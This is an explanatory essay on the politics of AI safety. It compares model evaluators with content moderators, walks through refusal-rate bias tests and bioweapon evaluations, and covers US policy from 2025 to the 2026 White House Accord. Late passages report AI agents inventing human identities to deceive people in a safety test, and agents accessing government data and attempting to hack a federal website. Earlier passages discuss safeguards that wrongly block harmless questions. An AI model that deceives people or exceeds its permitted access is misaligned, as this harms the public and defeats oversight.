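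| Who decides | Platform staff, under company rules and the law | The AI company, through training and instructions | Evaluators choose what to report; the company usually decides what to do |
| Typical errors | Removing a true post; leaving up a fraud | Declining a fair question; helping only one side | Missing a real danger; reporting one that exists only in the test |
| What outsiders can check | Removals, if the platform releases the records | Answers, by asking the same question in different versions | Published methods, but seldom the questions |

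Sacks's word "unfireable" points to another difference, since companies can fire their moderators. Critics of ethics-washing would want evaluators the company can't fire, while Sacks worries that such evaluators would answer to nobody. Both concerns are reasonable, because an evaluator can be independent of a company without being accountable to the public. For now, an evaluator who finds a danger can usually only report it, and the company may release the model anyway. If a law required evaluators' approval before release, they would have more power than any moderator, and companies would need published standards and a way to appeal.

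### A chatbot declines a political question

In September 2024, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa gave users reasons to vote for Harris, but told those who asked about Trump that it couldn't promote a candidate. Amazon called this an error and corrected it.

A chatbot's refusal to answer a voter's question can come from a written policy, a filter that screens questions, or training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the chatbot learns behavior that nobody wrote down. The company is responsible for all of these. It hasn't removed anybody's post, and the voter can ask a rival chatbot. But one change to the chatbot affects every user at once, and a person who gets a slanted answer isn't told that it is slanted.

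The comparison with trust and safety mostly holds here. "Harmful" and "sensitive" are as vague as "misinformation", and the staff who interpret them may share a political outlook. But bias is easier to test for in a chatbot, because a tester can change the party named in a prompt and keep everything else the same. Researchers couldn't establish whether Twitter treated Trump's supporters unfairly because the two sides had posted different things.

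For example, a researcher might send a chatbot 500 requests about Republican politicians, then send them again with Democratic names. If the chatbot declines 30 requests in the first set and 10 in the second, the refusal rates are 6% and 2%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.06 × 0.94/500 + 0.02 × 0.98/500), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 4-point gap is more than three times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The researcher can run this test with only an account, without internal documents or permission. The test still requires some judgment, because identical treatment isn't always right. If one politician has a criminal conviction and the other doesn't, honest answers about their records will differ.

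A company that chose a one-sided rule itself might defend it as its own expression, as platforms can after *Moody v. NetChoice*. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did. If an official had instead threatened the company into adopting the rule, that would be jawboning.

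### An evaluator tests for help with bioweapons

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company gives her early access, perhaps to a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. She asks it questions that experts have already answered, particularly about the practical problems that beginners fail to solve, and compares its score with that of trained biologists. In a more expensive test, one group of novices gets the model and another gets only the internet, and experts grade their work without knowing which group it came from.

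A virologist who assesses whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon can overestimate or underestimate the danger, but her mistake would be about biology. Two virologists who vote for different parties should be able to agree on whether the advice would work. Deciding how much risk justifies a safeguard depends on values. Anthropic made that decision for itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

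Like content moderation, an AI safeguard that filters dangerous questions also blocks some harmless ones. Suppose users ask 100 million questions, 100 of them from people planning an attack. A filter that blocks 95% of those 100 and 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, many of them presumably from students and working scientists. A filter for political misinformation with the same error rates would be hard to defend. The AI safeguard may be worthwhile because a single successful attack could start a pandemic, but biologists who are wrongly blocked still deserve a way to appeal.

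This work is far harder for outsiders to check than a chatbot's politics. If evaluators published their questions, they might help an attacker, and companies could train models to pass. The American government has the same problem. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes "secret benchmarking" of AI under an order Trump signed in June 2026. Sacks's complaint about trusting experts therefore applies best to the part of AI safety that has least to do with political speech. Evaluators could partly answer this complaint by publishing their methods and error rates and letting a second team with security clearance repeat a sample of the tests.

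In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026), a lawyer, makes the broader legal objection that the demands of people like Eliezer Yudkowsky amount to draconian government control over "speech and publication". Byrne also sees no evidence that AI will destroy humanity or that state control is the right response. The free-speech objection has some force against a ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because publishing them is arguably speech. It has much less force against a rule requiring companies to test whether their models could help someone make bioweapons, because such a rule does not restrict what anyone can say.

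### The argument enters official documents

Republicans in Congress had adopted the analogy long before Sacks's post. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that called AI "Censorship's Next Frontier". On 13 March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Musk's xAI, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about AI. He wanted to know whether officials had coerced or colluded with companies to censor lawful speech.

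Jordan's letters did not require any company to build its models differently, though a committee can follow a request with a subpoena. Asking for the records was sensible, since the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had lost partly because they could not clearly link officials to removals. But Jordan asked only about the previous administration, and pressure on AI companies from Trump's officials would be censorship under the same test.

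J.D. Vance had given the best-known statement of the new attitude a month earlier, on 11 February 2025, when he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, though he added that not all safety concerns would be dropped. He promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also distinguished between protecting a child from an online predator and preventing an adult from seeing an opinion that a government considers misinformation. That distinction is a good one, and an evaluator who tests whether a model will help with bioweapons is much closer to the person protecting the child.

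The speech did not create or remove any duties. Trump had already removed one on his first day in office by revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Most of the technical work continued. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that the institute had launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million. The institute was still testing the most advanced models in 2026. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that in one test, AI agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Companies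 voluntarily let the institute test their models both before and after the change.

The American changes affected researchers more than AI companies, none of which had to alter a product. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary standards, had sent a revised agreement to the organisations working with its AI Safety Institute. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped requests for work on labelling AI-made content. The partners' research programme therefore changed in substance as well as in name.

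That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had regulatory power. It kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The continued testing is hard to reconcile with the idea that such tests had been a cover for censorship. The center also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems, including for malign influence.

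### "Woke AI"

The order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025 created duties. Its title referred to preventing "woke AI" in the federal government, and the White House repeated that wording in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes the aim as protection against "ideological bias". For years, people who worked on bias in AI had mostly used the word to mean unfair treatment of women and minorities. The order treated some attempts to correct that kind of bias as bias to be removed. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

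The order requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Under guidance issued in December 2025, agencies must write these requirements into their contracts. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system.

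The order is much closer to what critics feared from trust and safety than a bioweapons test is, because officials are setting a standard for political content and attaching a financial penalty. A company that trains one model for all its customers may change everyone's answers to keep a federal contract. Someone also has to decide which views are dogma, and the order names an example from only one side. However, any buyer may specify what it wants, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It also lets companies comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, which is much milder than dictating answers.

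The change in vocabulary was never complete. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still praised "responsible AI adoption". According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the order also set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and gave the government early access to those with strong hacking abilities. The administration had earlier removed "safety" from an institute's name, but the order expanded the work that institute had been set up to do.

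### The turn of 29 September 2026

Two weeks after President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the accord covers protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

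Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. The signatories already disagreed with the administration about what came next. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei called the Accord, which mentions possible future laws, only "a start". Eleven days earlier, Sacks had described evaluators inside AI companies as the new censors. He had now accepted that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own models, though this didn't flatly contradict his earlier criticism, because the Accord's evaluators aren't necessarily embedded in the companies or impossible to fire.

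Hashim and Irwin report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It put Emil Michael, who had called AI safety a "dystopian" ideology the previous month, in charge of setting up ways to report incidents. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six include SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

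On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but sets no date for the switch. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition.

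Federal agencies have been slow to adopt the new term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some still used "AI", although Trump had called people who didn't use the new term "the enemy". On 4 December Trump said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which does not fit well with calling its risks a hoax.

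Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order applies the word to all AI, including spam filters, which makes it harder to talk about the systems that people who fear extinction want to stop. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which would mean a ban on all AI if the term were used as the government now uses it.

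Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the new name as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Rebranding probably explains the name, but it doesn't explain why a company would need auditors. Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. Some of these affected the government directly. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

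The administration was also divided. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Atlantic*, describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted Washington to stay out. Wiles and Bessent had won a similar argument before the June order. Trump had pulled that order at the last minute, and according to Transformer, Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director revived it after Sacks had tried to kill it. On this account, the Accord was less of a reversal than it looked, and Trump's posts were a poor guide to what his staff were doing. The Accord gave those open to regulation auditors but created no new law, which suited the other side.

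Winning votes may have been another reason. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Hashim and Irwin write that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation. But the White House set the deadlines for a month after the November elections, when it could have let the matter drop if votes had been its only reason.

None of these explanations accounts for the Accord's lack of any limit on the pace of development. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) suggests that because the administration regards American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, it can treat slowing down as the greater danger. The companies also had reason to prefer a voluntary pact to a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, two weeks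 after he had publicly questioned why they suddenly wanted to be reined in. The standards due in January should help distinguish between these explanations. If they let auditors report a dangerous model to someone outside the company, the White House was probably worried about the failures, but if a company can meet them by showing that it has a safety team, Politico's word "rebrand" will apply to both the Accord and the name.
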